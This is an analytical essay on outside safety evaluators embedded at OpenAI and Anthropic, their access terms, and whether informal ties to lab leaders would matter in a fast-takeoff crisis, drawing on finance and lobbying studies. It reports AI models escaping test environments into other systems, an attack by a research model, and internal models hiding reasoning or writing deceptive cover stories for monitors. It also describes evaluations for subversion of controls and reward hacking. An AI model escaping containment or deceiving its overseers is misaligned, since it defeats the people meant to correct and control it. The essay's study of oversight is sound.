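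This went well beyond the usual outside testing, in which a lab gives a group an early version of a model before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. Someone who tests a finished model can describe what it does, but may be unable to find out how the company trained it or what staff did when it misbehaved.

Neither promise was a contract. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including both labs, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so an evaluator whom a company turned away couldn't enforce it in court. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, announced two days after the signing, showed the risks of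 relying on the labs to supervise themselves.

One of the three, Mikita Balesni, later wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made a public commitment, and "nobody had a good answer." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his account in the newsletter thezvi.

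Some negotiation was unavoidable, because a short public pledge doesn't specify which files an assessor may open or what she may publish. But Balesni also heard that the talks were far from what Altman had promised, and the auditors apparently couldn't use his promise to settle the matter.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry hasn't settled on standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

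Accenture was already a close business partner. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm, a practice built around Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A group of evaluators has since argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture clearly doesn't meet that standard. If its evaluators wrote a damaging report about Claude, they could hurt a product their colleagues sell to clients.

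Anthropic doesn't let people with close personal ties to its staff serve as formal reviewers, but a partnership of this size may well be a bigger conflict of interest than sharing a house with an employee.

There are reasonable arguments for choosing Accenture. It has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small non-profit could survive losing access to the labs. Its consultants are also less likely to belong to the San Francisco circle of friends and former colleagues that connects many safety researchers to Anthropic. They may therefore ask blunter questions, though they may also take longer to find the right people to question.

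Anthropic has used METR as well. Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was investigating incidents in which Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. METR had also assessed, without pay, whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

On 5 November METR published a report on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to NPR, the report led to concern about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and some people in the field are calling for regulation. The report may therefore matter more to legislators than to Anthropic, which already knew how it was using its models.

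### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California sued the company the same day, but the lawsuit can't have started the process, because Balesni had seen auditors negotiating some six weeks earlier. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord.

The four organisations have different tasks:

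- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating.
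- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions the team will ask: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The team plans one report on training and another on the remaining questions.

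Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than inspection, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement resembled contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire evidently values its independence, but it may still want to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

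Apollo and Transluce have clearer terms than METR had a few months earlier. In June, METR relied on an informal understanding about what OpenAI could remove. Apollo now states publicly that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

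Transluce can ask for more access during its visit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its findings. A researcher who relies on a friendship with a lab leader would find it hard to publish what he refused to show her without risking the friendship.

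Transluce can also escalate disputes from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive its full, unredacted findings. The committee can halt a model's release under OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with Bonta, so Transluce has a written route to people with power over that decision, although they can still ignore its findings.

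The route matters most for models that OpenAI hasn't released. Transluce can study at least one of them but can't publish the results. If that model behaved as badly as the research model did in the July attack, the public wouldn't learn of it from Transluce's report, and the committee might be the only body outside OpenAI's management to see the evidence.

The table compares these agreements with the summer pilot and with Anthropic's arrangement.

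| Question | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI's November agreements | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the people? | METR and Redwood each sent one researcher | OpenAI chose the four organisations and must approve Transluce's staff | Anthropic chose Accenture, and Faculty leads the work |
| What may they see? | Internal code and documents, and some technical staff | Models, data and documents that OpenAI selects for each task | Access comparable to an employee's, by Anthropic's account |
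| Who pays? | METR's usual policy is to take no payment | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | Anthropic |
| Who may redact? | OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential information | No settled standard |
| Can they report refusals? | They couldn't disclose redactions on their own | Apollo and Transluce can | No settled standard |
| Can they delay a decision? | No known power | No known power, but Transluce can go to the committee that can halt a release | No known power |

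### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Other researchers have criticised OpenAI for this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations really seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can point out an assessor's blind spots. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

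Even Apollo can't talk freely to everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

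These rules may close off some informal ties. An OpenAI employee who is worried about a model might normally mention it to a friend at a safety organisation. If the friend joins Apollo's team and the employee isn't on the list, the friend has to involve OpenAI before discussing the concern, which an outsider with no agreement wouldn't have to do.

A list might also protect the employees on it, because they could show that OpenAI wanted them to talk. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October apparently had only informal permission for their outside contacts. But one of them, Tomek Korbak, was the official technical contact for METR, so employees on the approved list may still wonder how much they can safely say.

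METR's assessment is also narrower than METR wanted. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. According to Mother Jones, METR argued in October that outside investigators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine also objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the magazine's main complaints about access match Transluce's own statements.

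Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the most serious gap. An assessor who studies only the models might never learn of a mistake like the one in June, when on-call staff decided to let the hacking test continue.

Korbak thinks OpenAI wants to "quietly walk back" what he calls "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz noticed that the company cited the White House accord in its announcement but not Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy, because OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls and doesn't mention employee-level access.

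The labs have real reasons to be cautious about access. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. METR works with several competing labs, and even a careful researcher might find it hard to set aside at one company what she learned at another. Wider access also gives hackers more accounts and devices to target. OpenAI's rules for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and its spokesperson said there were no standards for embedded evaluations yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to the tools that matter most for judging its safety claims.

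These concerns justify vetting, escorts and company laptops. They are a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which safety staff an assessor may talk to, since it can already remove confidential information from her report. Anthropic has similar secrets and still promises employee-level access, although that may have been easier to offer to a business partner.

Some of the critics still welcomed the agreements. Nathan Calvin of Encode called them reasonable collaborations and a good first step if broader ones follow. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners even though, in his view, nobody had forced it to do anything.

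### What still depends on goodwill

A group that OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't like has no obvious way to gain access. METR had evaluated OpenAI's models before, and Apollo had worked with OpenAI on training models not to scheme against their developers. Having worked well with OpenAI probably helped both groups, though each also has skills that few other organisations have.

The arrangements are also short. Transluce's six weeks run from early December to around mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow them with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, covering more models and how test results affect release decisions, but they haven't finalised the details. The scope of METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, hasn't been agreed yet. Assessors who want to be invited back therefore still have a reason to soften their criticism.

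None of the terms Transluce lists would require OpenAI to tell it about a new incident. Apollo and METR might come across one in the records they study. But METR's records cover a single training run, so if an agent escaped from a different run, METR might have to rely on a call from someone at the company.

Written agreements also took longer to arrange than the emergency invitation in July, which had outsiders at work within nine days. OpenAI's November announcement came just over nine weeks after Altman's promise, and Transluce will start about three weeks after the announcement. An assessor already on site could respond to the next incident within hours, but only if OpenAI widened her task to include it. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as its example, but OpenAI limited the first assessment to one training run.

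## Do personal connections count for more in a crisis? Evidence from finance and politics

Only a handful of AI cases exist, and in most of them other explanations fit the outcome as well as a friendship does. Economists and political scientists have studied personal ties in much larger samples of banks, lobbyists and members of Congress. The closest parallel they have studied to an emergency at a lab is the 2008 financial crisis, when the US Treasury had to decide quickly which financial firms to support and on what terms.

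### The Geithner nomination

At about 3 p.m. on Friday 21 November 2008, news leaked that President-elect Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner as Treasury secretary. Geithner ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and knew the heads of some financial firms well. In *The value of connections in turbulent times*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) examined whether shares in those firms rose more than shares in similar firms whose executives he didn't know.

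They measured his connections to each firm in three ways. They counted its meetings with him in his official diary for 2007 and 2008, counted the non-profit boards and similar groups he shared with its executives or directors, and noted whether it had its headquarters in New York City, where he was likely to meet executives socially. Citigroup had by far the most meetings in the diary, with 34. Moody's, the credit rating agency, had two.

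They then used an event study, a standard way to estimate how a piece of news affects share prices:

1. Find out when investors learned the news. Here it leaked on Friday afternoon, and Obama confirmed it on Monday.
2. Estimate how each firm's shares normally move with the market. Acemoglu and colleagues used 250 trading days that ended 30 days before the leak.
3. Use that relationship to predict the firm's return on each day after the news. The prediction is α + βM, where M is the market's return that day, β is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and α is their average return when the market doesn't move.
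4. Subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
5. Add up the abnormal returns over several days and compare connected firms with unconnected ones.

Suppose a bank has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. If the market rises by 4%, the predicted return is 6%. If the bank's shares rise by 9%, the abnormal return is 3%.

This adjustment made a large difference because the whole market was very volatile. Before the adjustment, firms with meetings in Geithner's diary returned about 55% from the leak to the end of the tenth trading day after it, compared with 18% for the others. The adjustment reduced the gap from 37 percentage points to about 16.

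That Sunday, the government also agreed to put $20 billion into Citigroup and guarantee a pool of its troubled assets, which might have raised the share prices of similar banks on Monday. To keep this from distorting the comparison, Acemoglu and colleagues dropped the 10% of firms whose shares had moved most closely with Citigroup's, including the country's largest banks. They also matched each remaining connected firm with a weighted mix of unconnected firms whose shares had behaved similarly in the past.

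Connected firms were about 6% ahead of their matches by Monday's close and about 12% ahead after ten trading days. As a check, the researchers calculated the same figure for 5,000 random groups of unconnected firms. Very few of these groups had a lead as large as Monday's.

In January 2009 a Senate committee disclosed that Geithner had failed to pay more than $34,000 in taxes, which put his confirmation in doubt. Connected firms fell behind the others over the next few days and partly recovered once his confirmation looked likely. These movements are consistent with the November result, but the estimates were much less precise.

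### Why a crisis might make friends more valuable

Acemoglu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that officials who must act at once turn to people they already know. Congress had just created a $700 billion rescue fund, and the Treasury controlled access to it under criteria that few people understood. The new secretary would need ideas and staff quickly, and he was more likely to take calls from people he knew and hire people he trusted.

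Geithner's later hiring supports this. Almost all his key staff had some earlier connection to him, and most came from Wall Street firms he had dealt with in New York. One adviser, Lee Sachs, had worked with Geithner in the 1990s and introduced him to Matt Kabaker of the investment firm Blackstone, who joined the core team.

The researchers also tested other explanations. The result mostly held after accounting for how badly each firm had suffered in the crisis, which suggests that investors weren't just expecting a competent secretary to help the weakest firms. Even if Geithner had absorbed Wall Street's view that the largest banks needed protection, that wouldn't explain a gap between firms of similar size. Firms with ties to the other candidates for the job didn't gain in the same way. The researchers found no sign of corruption.

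Geithner may have met some firms in 2008 because they were in trouble. But when the researchers counted only his meetings in 2007, connected firms still clearly outperformed others by Monday's close, so ties from before the worst of the crisis seem to have been enough to give firms an advantage.

The evidence that a crisis made the difference is weaker, because it compares one secretary chosen in a crisis with a few people chosen in calmer times, some of whom had ties to only one firm. Goldman Sachs's shares fell slightly more than the market when its chief executive, Henry Paulson, became the nominee for Treasury secretary in 2006, during a boom. The researchers found no clear gains for connected firms after the nominations of three other recent secretaries. They also cite a study by Fisman and others that put the value of ties to Vice-President Dick Cheney at zero. But some political ties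 do have value in ordinary times. In another study they cite, firms linked to Republicans gained 3% to 5% relative to firms linked to Democrats when George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000.

The Geithner sample was also small. After the researchers removed Citigroup and similar banks, the main comparison included only 12 firms with meetings in the diary, and only three had more than two meetings. Without Blackstone, some of the short-term results were no longer statistically significant. The estimated ten-day gain also fell, from around 15% in a 2013 draft by Acemoglu and colleagues to about 12% in the published article.

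### Investors' guesses and officials' decisions

A rise in a firm's share price shows that investors expected the firm to do better, but not that Geithner took a call from it or changed a decision because of one. For 2009 and 2010, his first two years at the Treasury, Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant difference in profitability or market value between firms with and without ties to him.

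Investors may still have been right in November 2008. They might have expected a friend at the Treasury to be most useful if the financial system collapsed, which it didn't. A tie to Geithner would then have been like insurance, which can be worth buying even if the buyer never makes a claim. But investors may instead have overrated his friendships, and we can't tell which from the share prices.

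Acemoglu and colleagues also mention a study by Duchin and Sosyura that comes closer to actual decisions. It found that politically connected firms were more likely to receive money from the rescue fund and later performed worse than unconnected ones. This suggests that ties affected who got help and may have led to poorer choices. However, the study measured ties to Congress, and connected firms may have differed in other ways.

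### What lobbyists sell

Lobbying offers a much larger sample, though mostly from ordinary times. Many lobbyists in Washington used to work for the politicians they now lobby. They may command high fees because they know those politicians, or because they are capable and learned how government works. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same people usually have both advantages.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the value of lobbyists' contacts from the value of their expertise by studying what happened when a senator left office. A former aide then loses a useful contact but keeps her skills and experience. The researchers used lobbying firms' reports from 1998 to 2008 to compare lobbyists who lost a contact with others whose former employers, from the same party and chamber, stayed in Congress. Revenue fell by 24% on average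 for lobbyists who had worked for a departing senator.

The timing makes this fairly convincing. In the 2011 version of their paper, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists' revenue showed no downward trend before the senator left, dropped sharply in the following six months, and was still about 20% lower three years later. Lobbyists lost more when the senator had sat on a powerful committee, with losses of 36% for the Finance Committee and 31% for Appropriations. Those whose senator had sat on neither committee had no clear loss. In the House of Representatives, where each member has less power, the average effect was small and could have been due to chance.

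The Senate result depends on 88 lobbyists who lost a contact, and it may not apply to people who never worked for a politician. The researchers measured revenue as the value of the contracts a lobbyist worked on, and credited the full value of each contract to everyone named on it. The 2011 version of the study put the typical loss on this measure at about $182,000 a year. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* describes the loss as $177,000 a year in earnings, but the drop in a lobbyist's own pay may have been quite different.

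Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, directly compared contacts with expertise. They identified about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008, and called a lobbyist a specialist if most of her work covered a narrow range of issues. They couldn't observe friendships, so they treated a lobbyist's campaign donation to a politician as a sign of a connection.

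Lobbyists tended to switch issues when the politicians they were connected to did. For example, if a member of Congress moved from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who had donated to that member became more likely to take up defence. Clients paid about 8% to 10% more for a lobbying job if the team had a relevant connection, but only 3% to 5% more if it had a relevant specialist. When the researchers estimated each lobbyist's separate contribution to the price, they found no premium for specialists.

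They also found that when an issue suddenly attracted more lobbying money, lobbyists who weren't specialists moved into it, and the specialists' average revenue didn't rise. This is discouraging for an outside safety researcher, because it suggests that expertise may not become more valuable just because a subject becomes urgent. But a model's escape isn't much like an issue that is popular in Congress for a year, because nobody would have time to learn the subject.

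Expertise did seem to help people get a hearing from politicians of the other party. About 26% of the specialists with ties to a typical politician belonged to the opposing party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. Expertise may similarly help an outside researcher who has publicly criticised a lab get a hearing from its leaders.

The team that studied Geithner summarized this research on VoxEU, an economics website. They wrote that the way lobbyists followed their politicians suggested that knowing people matters more than understanding issues. Bertrand and colleagues were more cautious, concluding that lobbyists use both, that connections are scarcer, and that connected lobbyists may be valuable because politicians trust the information they pass on.

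### A meeting is not a vote

Lobbying fees, like share prices, reflect what people hope a connection will do. None of the lobbying studies shows that clients got better laws for their money. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge this, noting only that clients presumably expect something in return.

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman measured access in a field experiment published in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors.

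Because the organisation assigned the wording at random, the difference almost certainly came from the mention of donations. This is stronger evidence of cause than the share prices or lobbying fees. But the experiment involved only one organisation, and it measured who would attend a meeting, not whether anyone changed a vote afterwards. Of the four questions for testing an outsider's weight, the experiment helps answer whether the decision-maker heard her view, but it doesn't answer the last two.

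It also concerned money, not friendship. The visitors didn't need to know anyone in the office, because being described as donors was enough to get them a better meeting.

### When leaders stop listening

A crisis may make leaders less open to outside advice. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed research on how individuals, groups and organisations respond to danger. They proposed that under threat, people take in and use less information, control passes to fewer people at the top, and the organisation falls back on familiar responses. This can work well if the danger resembles an earlier one, but it can be disastrous if the problem is new.

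Staw and his colleagues drew on many kinds of evidence rather than measuring one effect in one sample, so their thesis has no single estimate comparable to the 6% or 24% figures. Some of their evidence concerned individuals under stress, and a company with lawyers, on-call staff and written procedures may react differently from a frightened person.

Their thesis and the Geithner study may both be right. If a leader under threat listens to fewer people, the remaining few are likely to be people the leader already trusts. A close friend could gain influence while everyone else loses it. Geithner fits this pattern, since he filled his team almost entirely with people he or his associates knew.

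An outside safety researcher can't be sure that a chief executive who trusts her judgement in calm months will consult her in a crisis. Once a model escapes, the executive may turn instead to lawyers, security staff and the largest investor. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used security advisers before safety researchers. This is consistent with the threat-rigidity thesis, but the company may have had more urgent work for the advisers.

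### What applies to labs

The most useful result for labs is probably that a tie has to form before a crisis. Geithner's meetings in 2007 already predicted which shares would rise, and a chief executive with three days to make a decision has little time to find out whether a stranger is reliable. The lobbying research suggests that a tie is worth little once the contact loses power. After Dario Amodei left OpenAI, outsiders who knew the lab mainly through him were in much the same position as lobbyists whose senator had retired.

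Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The executives Geithner knew ran firms whose condition mattered to the whole economy, and they knew about parts of the financial system that the Treasury needed to understand. Lobbyists could offer donations or a client's support. Most outside safety researchers have no money or votes to offer. They have expertise, but lobbyists earned less from expertise than from contacts, and a lab's own staff usually know more about its models than any outsider does.

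The requests differ too. Bankers who called the Treasury in 2008 wanted public money or easier terms, and the officials who agreed to these requests did not pay for them personally. A safety researcher is more likely to ask a lab's leaders to delay a release or stop a training run, which could cost the leaders' own company a great deal.

These studies mostly compare people who have a connection with people who don't, so they can't be used to predict what happens when both sides have one. In OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, for example, the directors and Altman each had a network, and people in Altman's could offer the staff jobs.

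It would also be hard to repeat this research on AI companies. Acemoglu and colleagues could count Geithner's meetings because his diary was public, and the lobbying studies relied on reports that US law requires. A lab's chief executive doesn't have to disclose who called during an emergency.

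## Would informal ties work during a fast takeoff?

In a fast takeoff, an outside safety researcher would have to rely on ties she already had, as the bankers who knew Geithner did in 2008, and she might have hours rather than days to use them. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to bring METR in, even though people at the two organizations already knew each other.

### Four steps that all have to work

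For the researcher's call to make a difference, she has to learn of the problem in time, reach someone who can make the decision, and give advice that person can use the same day. That person also has to be willing and free to follow it. The chance of success is the product of the chances of these four steps, each assuming the earlier ones have worked.

Nobody has measured these chances, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3:

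0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045, or 4.5%

| Change to the illustration | Chance that the leader follows her advice |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| She is likelier to learn in time (0.5 becomes 0.9) | 8.1% |
| The leader is likelier to be willing and free (0.3 becomes 0.6) | 9% |
| Both | 16.2% |

Doubling any one of the chances doubles the result, so the least likely step usually leaves the most room for improvement. The result would reach only 9% if she were certain to learn of every problem in time, but 15% if the leader were certain to be willing and free. Her real influence would be smaller than any of these figures, because some leaders who followed her advice would have done the same without it.

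The steps also depend on one another. A chief executive who trusts the researcher is more likely to tell her early, take her call and do what she suggests. Suppose half of all leaders are open to her, with chances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 for the four steps, and half are closed, with chances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The average for each step is the same as before, but she now succeeds about 22% of the time with an open leader and 0.2% of the time with a closed one, which is about 11% overall. Multiplying the averages gives 4.5%, which is too pessimistic. However, nearly all of the extra success comes from leaders who were already inclined to listen, and they may need her least.

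Success at one step sometimes makes a later one harder. If a friend breaks a promise of secrecy to warn an outside researcher, she gets the news early, but the chief executive may spend their call trying to find out who told her.

Several outsiders with separate ties to the leader would help with the first three steps. In the original illustration, each has a 15% chance of getting usable advice to him in time, so if three try independently, at least one succeeds about 39% of the time. But the leader is willing and free to act in only 30% of cases, so the overall chance is about 12%, and adding more outsiders could never raise it above 30%. The extra outsiders would add very little if they all relied on the same employee for news, and if their advice conflicted, the leader could choose whichever he preferred. A group whose members knew different decision-makers, such as an executive and a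 director, would be more useful.

### Hearing about it in time

The most dangerous model in a fast takeoff might be one that the public never sees. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the labs wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a lab well ahead of its competitors could keep its best models to itself and still sell products slightly better than theirs. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

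An outsider would then depend on friends inside the lab, who might not know either. A former OpenAI engineer quoted by Gizmodo said information was strictly divided among Slack workspaces with layers of permissions. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was using a system called "tenting" to limit how many staff knew about each project in development.

These barriers seem to have had large gaps. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anyone who could access OpenAI's code could also see the technical details of many projects. The company is now closing such gaps. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and the Justice Department charged an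 OpenAI engineer with planting it. Better protection against spies will also make it harder for a worried employee to find out what another team is doing. Outsiders can hardly object, since a stolen model could be very dangerous too.

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang in October 2026 is the clearest case of secrecy ending an informal tie. Their outside contact was Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI began looking for a leak after a news site published a story about the design of its Astra model on 1 September. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app, to disappear. OpenAI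 fired them a week later.

All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Balesni had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about at least one subject, a proposal on model design, and says he removed company secrets from the version he shared. A lab can reasonably want to know whether its staff are giving away valuable designs, but disappearing messages make it hard for an innocent employee to prove that he hasn't.

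OpenAI had already fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By his account, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the company's other complaints included a private message to a friend predicting that governments would take over general AI development.

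Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. Engadget quotes Wang warning that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

People at the labs haven't stopped talking altogether. Mills found her sources less than two months after the firings. Cotra also thought it very plausible that news of an intelligence explosion would leak because staff would be uncomfortable keeping it secret. But an employee who tells a reporter in November that the models are frightening takes a smaller risk than one who calls a friend within hours of a particular incident, when only a few people could be the source. Anthropic's stock market listing may also make such calls harder, because a listed company has to be careful about privately sharing news that could move its share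 price.

A formal arrangement doesn't necessarily fill the gap. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", but it told its employees not to share certain information with them, including model architectures (the models' internal designs). A model's architecture can determine whether humans can follow its reasoning, which was Balesni and his colleagues' concern.

### Reaching someone who decides

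The chief executive may be the wrong person to call. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue in June 2026, a researcher who had only Altman's number would have reached someone who could stop the test but did not know he needed to.

In a fast takeoff, AI systems might make many of these decisions. Cotra pointed out that requiring human approval for everything limits how fast progress can go, so an extremely fast takeoff would require AIs to do most of the management and review. She wants labs to report how many of their code changes are both written and reviewed by AI. As AIs take over more of this work, an outsider would have fewer human decisions to influence and less time to influence each. The outsider would have to reach someone with the authority to switch off the automated process, probably before it had done anything alarming.

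An outsider's idea can still reach a lab's leaders quickly. In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that let models reason at length without writing their thoughts down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Pachocki publicly voiced the same worry in September and later proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Altman called Pachocki's proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

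This may be a case of influence through friendship. Greenblatt needed only one sympathetic employee to get his text into a channel that the chief scientist could read. But Pachocki may never have opened the link, and he may have held these views already. No public evidence connects his proposal to Greenblatt's draft. The idea also had a whole summer to spread, and it concerned future designs, so it wouldn't have interrupted a training run that night.

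### Giving advice that someone can use that day

With only a few hours, the researcher would gather far less evidence than Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did in six days at OpenAI. She could still suggest simple, reversible steps, such as cutting the agents' internet access, saving the logs and delaying the next run by a day. But she could only guess how dangerous the model was or whether a repair had worked.

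A leader who knows secret information may also discount advice from someone who doesn't, and the insiders' head start would matter more as progress sped up.

An outside researcher might compete for the leader's attention mainly with the lab's own AI. Cotra noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more and more on AI systems in their safety work. A chief executive could ask an internal model about an incident at any hour, and it could read every log before the researcher had time to respond. Its advice might well be better than hers on most questions.

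But the model may have caused the trouble itself, or be closely related to the one that did. Some sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write deceptive cover stories for the people monitoring them. One researcher warned that models smarter than their makers would "be able to trick us successfully". A human outsider isn't a copy of the model and doesn't work for the lab, so a leader has a good reason to call her even if she is slower and knows less. However, she will probably also need AI to read the evidence, and in August METR and Redwood relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. To offer an independent opinion, an outsider would do better to have a different developer's model ready, along with the lab's permission to use it on confidential files.

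### A persuaded leader with little room to act

Some leaders hear good advice for years and don't follow it. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about weak security with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. These insiders had access and relevant knowledge, but some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders in such a tense race "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and responds decisively to risks. Its reassignment of engineers came soon after the Hugging Face attack, and the attack may have been more persuasive than the warnings.

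Competition limits what even a leader who agrees with the outsider can do, because a lab that slows down alone may be overtaken. Cotra thought a clear public warning might give companies perhaps 6 to 18 months to coordinate and put their AIs to work on protection instead of faster progress. An outsider with friends at two competing labs might help them start talking. But she couldn't easily tell either lab how far ahead the other was without betraying a confidence.

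Governments can also restrict a leader. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Altman told staff that the federal government had asked for a staggered release and would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*. Officials slowed that release, but officials afraid of losing a race with China might speed one up. A friend of the chief executive could do little about that and might be better off knowing one of the officials.

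Investors also influence lab leaders' decisions, especially now that Anthropic has public shareholders. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety, and some thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August. Leaders therefore have some freedom to stop for days or weeks, at least after a public scandal. The researcher is more likely to succeed by asking for a short delay than by asking the lab to give up its lead.

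### Ten people on the inside

People who already trust each other can skip introductions and background checks, and may be able to settle in one phone call what strangers would need a meeting to discuss. Korbak and colleagues call this working in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" and consider it essential to reaching superintelligence safely. The quick start of the July investigation supports the claim that existing trust saves time.

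The chief executive may not have to be part of the relationship. Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025), developed partly in conversation with Greenblatt, describes a hypothetical lab that talks about AI risk but doesn't take the danger of misaligned models seriously, though ten of its employees do. They have very little political capital, and the company tolerates them only while that is easier than firing them. If they make a colleague's job harder, the company will undo whatever they did.

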